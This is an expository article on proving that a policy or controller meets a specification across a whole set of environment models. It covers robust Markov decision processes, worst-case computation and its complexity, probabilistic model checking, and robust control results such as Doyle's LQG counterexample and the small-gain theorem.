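# Guarantees that hold across a set of possible environment models

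## What does it mean for a guarantee to hold across a set of models?

A guarantee across a set of models is a proof that one way of acting meets a stated requirement in every model in the set. Each model is a mathematical description of the environment. Control engineers, operations researchers, statisticians and economists work with such guarantees, and some AI researchers hope to give them for AI systems.

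A proof of safety depends on its premises. A proof that an autopilot will never stall an aircraft, for example, starts from premises about air, wings and engines, which together form a model. If the model is wrong, the aircraft may stall even though the proof is valid. Proving the same claim for many models at once gives some protection, because the claim can then fail only if reality differs from every model in the set.

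### Models, policies and specifications

An environment model is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions. It may be deterministic, with a single outcome for each action, or probabilistic. The usual probabilistic form is the Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. In a warehouse model, the state might be today's stock, the action might be the size of today's order, and the probabilities would be those of each possible level of stock tomorrow. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

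A policy, which engineers call a controller, is a rule that chooses each action from the observations so far. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it as a map from every finite history of states and actions to a probability distribution over the next action, so a policy can use memory and randomness. A simple thermostat is a policy that uses neither.

A specification is a precise statement of what must or must not happen, such as "the shelves are never empty" or "the robot reaches its charger with probability at least 0.9". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which proposes building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, treats a specification as a function that takes a policy and an environment model and returns a number between 0 and 1. Under this definition, a policy is safe or unsafe only relative to a specification and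 a model, and it may meet a specification in one model but fail it in another.

Models usually come from data. The natural approach is to count how often each action led to each state, treat the frequencies as probabilities, and compute the best policy for the resulting estimate, called the nominal model. Grand-Clément points out that a policy that does well in the estimated model may not do well under other probabilities, even close ones. Optimisation can make this worse. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that searching for the policy with the highest score in an estimated model tends to select policies that look good because of the estimate's errors. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, error maximization or overfitting, depending on the field.

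A model set is the collection of environment models for which the guarantee is proved. It often consists of every model near the nominal one. If the nominal model, estimated from data, has a transition probability of 0.30 and the chosen margin is 0.05, the set contains every model in which that probability lies between 0.25 and 0.35 and every other transition probability is also within the margin of its estimate. The margin can be wider where observations are few. Much of the literature calls a model set an "uncertainty set" or, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, an "ambiguity set".

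### From one model to all of them

Write π for the policy, φ for the specification, M for a model and 𝓜 for the model set. An ordinary proof of safety and a proof across a set then establish different claims:

- *Single-model claim:* policy π meets specification φ in model M.
- *Set-wide claim:* for every model M in 𝓜, policy π meets specification φ in M.

If φ holds for every model in 𝓜 and the real environment behaves like one of them, then φ holds in reality, and nobody needs to know which model it is. A guarantee for a single model M is much less useful because it requires the real environment to behave exactly like M. No warehouse has a transition probability of precisely 0.30, but it may well have one between 0.25 and 0.35.

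When the specification concerns a quantity, such as a success probability or an expected reward, a single number sums up the set-wide claim. Let R(π, M) be the result that π achieves in M. The robust value of π is the worst such result over the set:

V(π) = min R(π, M), taken over all M in 𝓜.

A policy's robust value is its minimum value across the models in the set, or the greatest lower bound if there is no worst model. A policy achieves at least c in every model exactly when its robust value is at least c, so finding the best guarantee means finding the policy with the highest robust value. Many authors describe this as a game in which the decision maker picks a policy and an adversary called "nature" then picks the worst model. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) uses this description throughout. The game is a way to describe the minimum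 and doesn't assume that the real environment is hostile.

A guarantee requires one policy that works in every model, which is a stronger condition than every model having some policy that works. In a small example from Grand-Clément, a decision maker repeatedly returns to a fork. In one model the left branch always leads to a good state and the right branch to a bad one, and in the other model the reverse is true. Each model has a policy that succeeds every time, but no fixed choice of branch succeeds in both. Without memory, the best guarantee comes from tossing a fair coin at each visit, which leads to the good state half the time in either model. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, note where the branch led, and take the good branch from then on. Its robust value is much higher because the first outcome reveals which model is true.

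### Averaging over models and quantifying over them

There is another way to take several models seriously, which is to give each a weight and average. Suppose that two plans have these probabilities of success in three models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 | | |
| Plan A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.956 | 0.40 |
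| Plan B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.914 | 0.90 |

Plan A does better on average across the three models, but plan B does much better in the worst case. If the specification is "succeed with probability at least 0.9", B meets it in all three models, so the guarantee holds across the set for B. It does not hold for A, because A fails the specification in Model 3, however little weight that model is given.

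The figure of 0.956 is the success rate to expect if someone drew a model at random, with these weights, each time the plan ran. Usually, though, one model (if any) is true and stays true, so over many runs plan A will succeed about 99%, 98% or 40% of the time, not 96%. Someone who acts on the average accepts a 5% chance that the true model is the one in which A fails more often than it works.

The average also depends on weights that may be hard to justify. A has the higher average only while Model 3's weight is below about 0.12, with the rest split evenly between Models 1 and 2. With equal weights on all three models, A averages 0.79 and B averages 0.91. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024), which scores a policy by its mean return over weighted models, reports that earlier work either assumes the weights are accurate or makes them equal.

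The worst case doesn't depend on how the models are weighted. B's worst case is 0.90, and no weighted average of 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90 can be lower, so a guarantee that holds for every model also holds for every weighting of the models. The worst case does depend on which models are in the set. Without Model 3, the worst cases become 0.98 for A and 0.91 for B. Using the worst case therefore replaces the question of how likely Model 3 is with the question of whether it belongs in the set, which is cruder but often easier to answer.

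One can also ask for both a worst-case guarantee and a good average. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) describes strategies with guarantees against every environment in a set and, separately, strategies that combine a worst-case guarantee with good expected performance. The same combination makes sense across models. One can require a floor in every model, then choose the policy with the best average among those that meet it. With a floor of 0.90, only B does.

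### When there are no probabilities to assign

The case for requiring a guarantee to hold across a whole set of models is strongest when no probability weights on the models deserve trust, since someone who trusts the weights has little reason to ignore them. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable "risk" from "true" uncertainty, which is unmeasurable. Knightian uncertainty now means uncertainty to which one assigns no single probability.

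*Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) introduces the idea with two urns of black and white balls. One urn is known to be half black, and the proportion in the other is unknown. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whether the winning colour is black or white. No single probability of drawing black from the unknown urn fits both preferences, because it would have to be below 0.5 for bets on black and above 0.5 for bets on white. A set of probabilities can fit both if people compare worst cases. For example, if the probability of black in the unknown urn is anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet on either colour there has a worst-case chance of winning of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the known urn.

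Hill also reports a standard complaint about deciding by worst cases. If nothing is known about the urn, the probability of drawing black would seem to range from 0 to 1, so the worst case for a bet on black is certain loss. A decision maker who goes by worst cases would rather bet on black from an urn known to hold one black ball and ninety-nine white ones, which seems absurdly cautious. One reply is that people may use a narrower set of probabilities than their information dictates. But then it is hard to tell whether the narrower set expresses a belief about the urn or just a greater tolerance of uncertainty. That may not matter much for a choice between bets, but it matters for a safety guarantee, because the guarantee applies only if the true environment is in the set, and tolerance of uncertainty is no evidence that it is.

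A single description can include both Knightian uncertainty and ordinary probability. In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, Hansen and Sargent (2004) describe a decision maker who uses probabilistic models but refuses to assign probabilities to the models themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a "world model" as returning a *set* of probability distributions for each state and action, so one world model represents a whole set of models. A closed, convex set of distributions that represents a belief is called a credal set.

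### Sound without being exact

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a description of the world can be imprecise and still true. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is true whether the temperature is 12 or 49. The essay is responding to a common objection to all formal guarantees, that a model of the world is not the world itself. It quotes the critic Andrew Dickson, who holds that proofs will at best concern simplified and uncertain representations of the world.

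Logicians call a description sound if everything that follows from it is true, and complete if everything true follows from it. A safety proof needs soundness but not completeness. More exactly, it needs a sound overapproximation, which is a description that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If a pipe fails at 60 degrees and its temperature stays below 50 in every behaviour the description allows, then the real pipe is safe, because its real behaviour is among those checked.

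If a description of the environment is sound, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do, then any specification proved under it also holds in the real environment. But a specification can hold in the real environment without being provable from the description. For example, if the description only limits a pipe's temperature to below 50, nobody can use it to prove that the temperature stays below 45, even if the real temperature never passes 20. A failed proof may therefore mean either that the system is dangerous or that the description is too loose. Proving that the pipe warms to at least 30 would also require a lower limit in the description. A description that allows every behavior is sound, but hardly any useful specification holds under it.

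Between these extremes, a set of models can cover things that nobody can model exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as a class of possible behaviours, without predicting which will occur, and having the verifier check the specification against every combination. This leaves open whether anyone can write down a class that is wide enough to be sound but narrow enough to prove something.

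Good performance does not show that a model is sound. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model. An approximation with three extra springs turned out to be good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it had no certified error bound. A proof about the simulated robot would therefore have held only for that one model, and extending it to the real table would require a bound on how far real bounces depart from simulated ones.

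### Where the idea came from, and what decides its worth

Several fields arrived at this way of thinking with little contact between them, which is why the same object has so many names. In operations research, Herbert Scarf studied in 1958 how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In the 1960s, statisticians including Peter Huber looked for methods that still work when the data are contaminated. Control engineers designed systems that keep working when their parameters vary. Economists started from Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, and in 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preference. Kuhn and colleagues, who trace most of this history, say the work in control developed independently of robust optimisation.

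The value of such a guarantee depends on how much performance it gives up and whether the set contains the true model. In the table, choosing B over A lowers success by seven percentage points if Model 1 or Model 2 is true, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that focusing only on the worst case can be too conservative for practical use. Adding models makes the set more likely to contain the true one, but it may lower a policy's robust value and cannot raise it.

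When a set of models is built from data, statistical theory can sometimes give a probability that the set contains the true model, called its coverage. Even a small chance of error adds up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a policy provably meets its specification over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000.

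## How is the worst case computed when transition probabilities are uncertain?

If a transition probability may lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35, the set contains infinitely many models, so nobody can compute a policy's robust value by checking every model. For an important class of sets, a fast method finds the worst probabilities for one state and action at a time. Outside that class, finding the worst case for even a single policy can be intractable.

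### A worked example

Suppose a machine's operation succeeds with probability between 0.6 and 0.8, needs another try with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and fails for good with probability between 0.05 and 0.15. The nominal probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. How likely is the operation to succeed eventually?

Each try succeeds with probability p, leads to a retry with probability q, or fails permanently with probability f. A retry puts the machine back where it started, so the probability x of eventual success satisfies x = p + qx. This gives x = p/(1 − q), which equals p/(p + f) because p + q + f = 1. At the nominal values, x = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

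Eventual success becomes less likely when p falls and when f rises, so the worst model has p = 0.6 and f = 0.15. The remaining 0.25 goes to a retry, which is within its range, and x = 0.6/0.75 = 0.80. The probability of eventual success is therefore at least 80% across the whole set. In the best model, p = 0.8, f = 0.05 and the retry probability is 0.15, so x is about 0.94.

Taking the unfavourable end of every range would not have worked, because 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 add up to 1.05. It is also not obvious which ends are unfavourable. Even in the worst model, a retry leads to success 80% of the time, whereas permanent failure never does, so a retry probability of 0.3 and a failure probability of 0.1 would raise x to about 0.86. The worst probabilities and the values of the outcomes therefore depend on each other. Simple algebra can find both for one state, but a model with thousands of states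 needs a systematic method.

### Robust decision processes

A robust Markov decision process is a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities may be any in a given set. The states, actions and rewards are the same in every model. The usual measure of a policy's result is its expected discounted return:

R(π, M) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. The robust problem is to find

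sup over policies π of inf over models M in 𝓜 of R(π, M).

"Sup" and "inf" extend maximum and minimum to cases where no policy or model attains the extreme value. Grand-Clément proves that some policy always attains the supremum, though that policy may need to remember the whole history.

Suilen and colleagues explain that two rules determine which probabilities nature may pick in the game against the agent. The first is whether nature must use the same probabilities each time the agent returns to a state. This often makes no difference for discounted returns, but for some other objectives, letting nature choose again on each visit makes the guarantee more cautious. The second is whether nature's choice in one state restricts its choices in other states.

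The set 𝓜 is (s,a)-rectangular if the transition probabilities for each state-action pair can be chosen independently of those for other pairs. 𝓜 is then the product of separate sets 𝓜(s,a), one for each pair. A set is s-rectangular if it is a product over states only, so the probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

Suilen and colleagues give an example with three unknown probabilities, x, y and z, where x and y belong to two actions in one state and z belongs to another state. If each can independently take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, the set is (s,a)-rectangular. If y must be twice x, the set is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular. If z must also equal x, the set is not rectangular. A robot whose wheels slip with the same unknown probability throughout a warehouse also has a non-rectangular set, because every state shares that probability.

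### The robust Bellman equation

Take an (s,a)-rectangular set, and let V(s) be the best return that any policy can guarantee from state s. Suppose that the agent takes action a and nature picks a distribution p over next states from 𝓜(s,a). The expected return is then the sum, over next states s′, of p(s′) × [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]. Nature makes this sum as small as it can, and the agent picks the action for which the smallest sum is largest. Therefore

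V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝓜(s,a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

This is the robust Bellman equation, which differs from the ordinary Bellman equation of dynamic programming only in taking a minimum. The retry example has no rewards or discounting, and success is worth 1 and permanent failure 0, so the equation becomes x = min(p × 1 + q × x + f × 0).

The equation uses a worst distribution for each state and action separately. Together these distributions form one model, and rectangularity ensures that this model is in the set. No policy can achieve more than V in that model. The policy that picks the maximising action in each state achieves at least V in every model, so V is the best guarantee any policy can give.

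If the set is not rectangular, the model assembled this way may lie outside it. The equation's solution is then the robust value for a larger, rectangular set. This is a valid lower bound for the original set, but it may be very cautious because it also protects against combinations of probabilities that the original set excludes. Grand-Clément also proves a converse, that if the equation gives the right answer for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions, the set must be rectangular once all mixtures of its models are included.

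An s-rectangular set requires a slightly different equation, in which the agent picks a probability for each action and nature then picks the transition probabilities for all actions in that state together. The fork from Grand-Clément's notes shows why. The left branch leads to the good state with probability p, and the right branch with probability 1 − p. Tossing a fair coin to choose a branch leads to the good state half the time, whatever p is. If nature could set the probabilities for each branch separately, it could make both branches bad, and the coin would not help.

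The coin helps only if nature has to choose p without seeing how the coin landed. Suilen and colleagues note that papers on s-rectangular sets often leave this assumption unstated. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the agent gains nothing from randomising, so there is always an optimal policy that takes a fixed action in each state. For s-rectangular sets, the optimal policy may involve irrational probabilities. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, two actions and only whole-number rewards, yet the optimal policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

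### Two algorithms

The robust Bellman equation has V on both sides, so the usual way to solve it is by repetition. Robust value iteration works as follows:

1. Start with any guess for the value of each state, such as 0.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in 𝓜(s,a) with the lowest expected value under the current guess.
3. Set the new value of each state to the highest of these lowest values.
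4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values barely change, then pick the action in each state that gives the highest value.

In the retry example, the successive values are 0, 0.6, 0.75, 0.7875 and 0.7969, approaching 0.80. Each round reduces the error to a quarter of its previous size, because the probability of another try is 0.25.

Discounting guarantees that the values converge to a single solution. Suppose that two guesses differ by at most d in every state. For any fixed action and distribution, the expected values then differ by at most γd, and taking minima and maxima cannot increase that difference. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Grand-Clément gives a bound on the number of rounds. If the first round changes the values by at most 1, 70 rounds are enough to get within 0.01 of the solution for γ = 0.9, and 922 for γ = 0.99.

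Robust policy iteration improves a policy directly:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Compute its worst-case value in every state.
3. In each state, switch to the action with the best worst case under those values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.

Step 2 is itself a decision problem, in which nature is the decision maker and its actions are the distributions in the set. Each round therefore takes more computation than a round of value iteration.

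Suppose the machine in the retry example also has a slower procedure, which succeeds with a probability of exactly 0.82 and otherwise fails for good. At the nominal probabilities, the fast operation is better, with a value of 0.875. Policy iteration might start with the fast operation, whose worst-case value is 0.80. The policy then switches to the slow procedure, which raises the value to 0.82. The algorithm then checks whether it would be better to try the fast operation once and use the slow procedure if a retry is needed. In the worst case, this has a value of 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.82 = 0.805, which is below 0.82, so the policy stays the same and the algorithm stops.

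### Intervals and the greedy solution

Both algorithms spend much of their time finding the worst distribution in 𝓜(s,a). This is easy if the set is defined by a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability, as in the retry example. A process with such bounds is called an interval Markov decision process. The bounds may come from counts of observed transitions, or from dividing the states of a continuous system into a finite number of cells.

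Linear programming can find the worst distribution, but a greedy method is faster. It first gives every next state its lower bound of probability. It then adds the remaining probability to the next state with the lowest value until that state reaches its upper bound, and continues with the next lowest until no probability is left.

In the retry example, the lower bounds are 0.6 for success, 0.1 for a retry and 0.05 for permanent failure, which leaves 0.25 to assign. Permanent failure has the lowest value, so it gets 0.10 first, which brings it to its upper bound of 0.15. A retry has the next lowest value and gets the remaining 0.15, for a total of 0.25. Success stays at 0.6. No other distribution within the bounds is worse, because any change would move probability from a less valuable outcome to a more valuable one. Sorting n next states by value takes about n log n steps.

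Lecture slides from PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, include an example in which the best action changes during the computation. A robot has to reach a goal. If it goes south from its starting square, it moves to the goal with probability 0.39 to 0.41, to a second square with probability 0.09 to 0.11, and otherwise to a square from which it cannot reach the goal. If it goes east, it moves to the second square with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays where it is. From the second square, its worst-case chance of reaching the goal is 0.46.

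After one round of value iteration, the starting square has a value of 0.39, from going south. In the second round, south is worth 0.436 and east 0.432. In the third, east is worth 0.4504, more than south, and the square's value then rises towards 0.46. South is better at first because early rounds count only the next few moves, and east is better only if the robot can keep trying.

For a guarantee about what happens eventually, determining whether a transition is possible at all can matter more than estimating its probability precisely. Suppose an action leads to the goal with probability at least ε and otherwise changes nothing. If ε is one in a million, repeating the action eventually leads to the goal with probability 1. If ε is 0, nature can set the probability to 0 and make the goal unreachable. The PRISM slides therefore assume that every transition either is impossible in all models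 or has a lower bound above zero.

### What goes wrong without rectangularity

For a general model set, the best policy may need memory, as it does at the fork with only two models. If each visit to the good state earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, Grand-Clément's formulas give a guarantee of about 2.37 without memory and about 4.29 with it.

The two-model set is s-rectangular but not convex, because it leaves out the models in between. If nature could also choose p = 0.5, both branches would be equally good, so there would be nothing to learn and memory would not help. Memory can also help in sets that are not rectangular, because if the same unknown number governs several states, what happens in one of them is evidence about the others.

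A second difficulty is that the best policy may depend on how the process starts. This example has the same payoffs as one of Grand-Clément's. A player starts in room A or room B and makes one decision. An unknown number p between 0 and 1 affects the payoffs in both rooms. In room A, her best action earns 1 − p on average. In room B, she can decline a bet and earn 0, or accept it and earn 2p − 1 on average.

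If she is certain to start in room B, she should decline, because p might be 0 and she would then lose 1 by accepting the bet. Now suppose that she starts in either room with equal probability and has to choose her policy in advance. If she plans to decline, she would earn nothing in either room if p is 1. If she plans to accept the bet half the time, she earns at least 0.25 on average whatever p is, because values of p that are bad for her in room A are good for her in room B. So no policy is optimal for both ways of starting. A policy with memory avoids this problem when the starting state is known for certain, because it can follow the best plan for the state it started in. Memory doesn't help when the start is random and the guarantee has to cover the average.

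The third difficulty is that evaluating a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and co-authors that turns the Hamiltonian cycle problem into a question about worst cases. That problem, which is NP-hard, asks whether a route along the edges of a graph can visit every vertex exactly once and return to its start.

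In the proof, each of the graph's n vertices is a state, and the agent has no choices. Nature chooses transition probabilities along the edges, but the probabilities into each state must also add up to 1. The process starts at one vertex and earns a reward of 1 each time it is there, so nature tries to keep it away for as long as possible. The condition on incoming probabilities keeps the average time between visits at or below n steps, so the return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ).

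Nature can achieve this minimum only if every trip back takes exactly n steps, which requires the graph to have a Hamiltonian cycle. For instance, with four vertices and γ = 0.9, a cycle through all of them gives a return of about 2.91, while one that misses a vertex gives at least 3.69. A fast way to compute the worst case would therefore also be a fast way to solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

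The worst case is hard to compute here because the condition on incoming probabilities links nature's choices in different states. Without that condition, the set would be rectangular and the computation would be easy. People often replace a non-rectangular set with a rectangular one that contains it, which gives a weaker guarantee.

### From 1973 to the results of 2026

Grand-Clément traces robust Markov decision processes to work by Satia and Lave in 1973. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published robust value iteration for (s,a)-rectangular sets. Iyengar also introduced a form of robust policy iteration. In 2013 Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem worked out which kinds of policy are sufficient under each form of rectangularity, and proved that policies for general sets may need memory.

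These algorithms approximate the robust value to any desired accuracy. It was harder to determine how fast an algorithm can find the exact value, and several papers made progress on this in 2026. The goal is a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on the size of the problem, such as the number of states and actions, and not on how many digits the probabilities have. Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that such algorithms exist for ordinary Markov decision processes with a fixed discount factor.

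*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) extended this to sets in which all the probabilities for a given state and action have the same margin of error. The obvious approach, treating each corner of the set as a separate action for nature, can require exponentially many actions. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) covers sets that limit the sum of the deviations.

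The second paper also explains that, for any closed (s,a)-rectangular set and a fixed discount factor, policy iteration needs only polynomially many rounds, so the overall difficulty depends on how hard it is to evaluate one policy. Evaluation can be hard even when the set has a simple shape, such as all distributions within a given Euclidean distance of the estimate. For that set, exact evaluation is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots reaches a given whole number. Asadi and colleagues describe that problem as open since 1976, with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

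Suilen and Pérez (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that policy iteration takes polynomial time for any (s,a)-rectangular set defined by linear inequalities, provided the discount factor is fixed. The running time may depend on the number of digits in the input numbers. They also show that a polynomial-time method for every discount factor would solve parity games, a type of game on graphs, in polynomial time, which researchers have long tried to do.

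*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) adds strongly polynomial algorithms for several more kinds of set, including intervals of any width and Wasserstein sets, which limit how much probability can move between next states, weighted by the distance it moves. A discounted version of the retry example would fall outside the earlier result, which requires equal margins, because its margins are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05.

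Zhong and Ye also show that, for any (s,a)-rectangular set defined by linear inequalities, a single linear program of polynomial size can give the exact robust value and all optimal policies that need no memory. A strongly polynomial algorithm for all such sets would also give one for linear programming in general, and whether one exists is a famous open problem.

These results change little for most users, because value iteration with the greedy method is already fast and an approximate value is usually good enough. The results also assume a fixed discount factor, but many safety specifications, including eventual success in the retry example, have no discounting.

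### What model checkers can verify

A model checker is a program that computes whether a model satisfies a specification, or with what probability. Suilen and colleagues write that the model checkers PRISM and Storm implement algorithms for robust Markov decision processes, and that such tools are more mature in formal verification than in AI research.

The simplest specifications concern the probability of reaching a goal or the expected cost of getting there. Others describe a sequence of events in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One example from the PRISM slides is "visit zone 1 while avoiding zone 3, then visit zone 4". A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how much of the task is done. It then combines the automaton with the decision process, so that each state records both where the robot is and what it has already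 done. This turns the specification into an ordinary problem of reaching a goal, which robust value iteration can solve.

The combined model has separate states for the same square before and after the visit to zone 1, and the worst-case computation can use different probabilities for each. If the real probabilities never change, the computed value is still a valid guarantee, but it may be lower than necessary.

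PRISM-games, a related model checker, handles several agents that act at the same time. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extended it to games with interval probabilities by adding nature as an extra player. PRISM-games can now check claims such as "the drone reaches its target with probability at least 0.95, whatever the other aircraft do" when the transition probabilities are uncertain too. If the players have directly opposed aims, this takes about as long as checking a game with known probabilities. If their aims only partly conflict, the natural solution to look for is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. But strategies that are in equilibrium in one model may not be in another, so a game can have an equilibrium in every model in the set without having one that holds across all of them.

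## How do engineers guarantee that one controller works for a whole family of systems?

Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that a controller can be optimal for its model and still fail on a system that differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount. Over the next few years, control engineers developed ways to design one controller for a whole family of systems. They describe the family as a nominal model plus a perturbation of limited size, and prove that no perturbation within the limit makes the controlled system unstable. They cannot compute a worst case state by state, as one can in a robust Markov decision process, because their models are mostly differential equations for continuous quantities such as speed and temperature.

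### Feedback and stability

A feedback controller measures a system, which engineers call the plant, and acts on the difference between the measurement and a target. In some chemical reactors, for example, a rise in temperature speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat. Suppose the temperature is x degrees above the target and, without cooling, x grows at x degrees per minute. A deviation of 1 degree then becomes 2.7 degrees after one minute and 20 degrees after three. A controller that cools the reactor by 5x degrees per minute changes the rate to x − 5x = −4x, so any deviation shrinks toward zero.

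A feedback loop is stable if limited disturbances cause only limited responses. If the reactor's cooling has only a fraction g of its intended effect, the rate becomes (1 − 5g)x, and the loop is stable only when g is above 0.2. The loop therefore stays stable if the cooling loses less than 80% of its effect. Engineers call this kind of tolerance a gain margin.

### Doyle's counterexample

A standard way to design a controller for a linear system with random Gaussian disturbances is to minimise the average of squared errors and squared control effort. This is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem. The optimal controller combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state of the plant from noisy measurements, with a feedback rule that acts on the estimate as if it were exact.

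When a controller can measure the whole state directly, the optimal rule has a guaranteed margin, so the loop stays stable even if the control has only half its intended effect. Doyle showed that LQG controllers, which estimate the state from noisy measurements, have no guaranteed margin.

His example has two state variables, one control signal u and one measurement y:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w
x₂′ = x₂ + mu + w
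y = x₁ + v

Here w and v are random noise, and m is the strength of the control, which is 1 in the model. The optimal feedback rule has a gain of f = 2 + √(4 + q), where q is the weight the designer gives to errors relative to control effort. The filter has a gain of d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where σ is the strength of the noise w. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(fd).

If q and σ are both 9,600, then f and d are both 100, and increasing m by 0.01% makes the system unstable. The margin is always less than 6.25%, and it shrinks towards zero as q and σ grow. If the controller could measure both state variables exactly, the loop would be stable for every m above 2/f, which is always less than a half.

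The problem comes from the filter, which predicts the effect of the control signal using m = 1. With high gains, a tiny error in that prediction has a large effect. In Doyle's example, a low weight on control effort and a high assumed noise level both make the design more fragile, although he pointed out that designers had often treated them as ways to make a design less sensitive.

The counterexample shows that optimality alone doesn't guarantee an LQG controller any margin, though a particular controller may still have one, so engineers have to check each design. Doyle also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter. In his example, if the designer assumes very strong noise that enters only where the control does, the controller can tolerate control strengths from about half to six times the nominal value.

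### The small-gain theorem

The real plant may differ from the model in ways that no single number describes, such as responding late, vibrating, or changing over time, so checking a few values of m is not enough. The small-gain theorem covers all such differences together, as long as their size is bounded.

The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can increase the size of a signal. Size here means the square root of the sum, over time, of the signal's squared value. Suppose two systems form a loop, with the output of each feeding the other. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if the product of their gains is less than 1.

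To see why, suppose a disturbance of size 1 enters the loop. Its size is at most g after one trip, at most g² after two, and so on. The total is at most 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g). If g = 0.8, the disturbance never produces a signal more than 5 times its size.

Adding up the trips like this assumes that the systems are linear. A different argument avoids that assumption. Let e be the signal at the point where the disturbance enters. It consists of the disturbance plus whatever comes back around the loop, so over any stretch of time

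size of e ≤ size of disturbance + g × size of e,

and therefore the size of e is at most the size of the disturbance divided by 1 − g. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, developed the theory without requiring the systems to be linear or constant over time. The guarantee therefore also covers a perturbation that keeps changing, like the version of the game in which nature may choose again at every visit to a state.

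Engineers apply the small-gain condition by treating the perturbation as one system and the entire nominal loop, which is already stable, as the other. Most useful feedback loops would not meet the condition if the two systems were the plant and the controller, because a controller has to react strongly. Such a loop is stable because the reaction opposes the deviation.

The small-gain condition may be stricter than necessary for one particular perturbation. But a set that contains every perturbation up to a given gain includes some that push in the worst direction at the worst time. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* gives a modified version of the theorem whose conditions for robust stability are both necessary and sufficient, even when the plant and perturbation are both nonlinear.

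### A test for relative error

If a stable linear system with fixed properties receives a sine wave, its output eventually becomes a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different amplitude and a shift in time. The system's frequency response records both changes as a complex number for each frequency. The system's gain is its highest amplification at any frequency, which engineers call the H-infinity norm.

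A common way to describe a family of plants is by relative error. Let P be the frequency response of the nominal plant. The model set then consists of all plants of the form

P(1 + WΔ),

where W is a fixed function of frequency and Δ is any stable system whose peak is at most 1. The size of W sets the largest relative error at each frequency. If W is 0.5 everywhere, the true response can differ from P by up to 50%, in amplitude, timing or both. Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, describes such a set as a "ball" of plants around a nominal one.

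This set is much larger than the set of models with an unknown coefficient. Since Δ can be a system of any complexity, the set includes plants with extra delays, vibrations and lags that the nominal model leaves out. W usually rises with frequency, because models tend to be less accurate for fast signals. For example, an unmodelled delay of 0.1 seconds hardly affects a signal that takes a minute to change, but it inverts a wave that repeats every 0.2 seconds, which is a relative error of 200%.

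Let L be the combined response of the plant and controller, and let T = L/(1 + L). T is the complementary sensitivity, which describes how the output responds to a change in the target. With the perturbed plant, L becomes (1 + WΔ)L, and the loop is on the edge of instability when 1 + (1 + WΔ)L equals zero at some frequency. This expression factors into

(1 + L)(1 + WΔT).

The first factor is never zero at any frequency, because the nominal loop is stable. The second cannot be zero if WΔT always has a size below 1. Since Δ has a size of at most 1, it is enough that

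peak of |WT| < 1.

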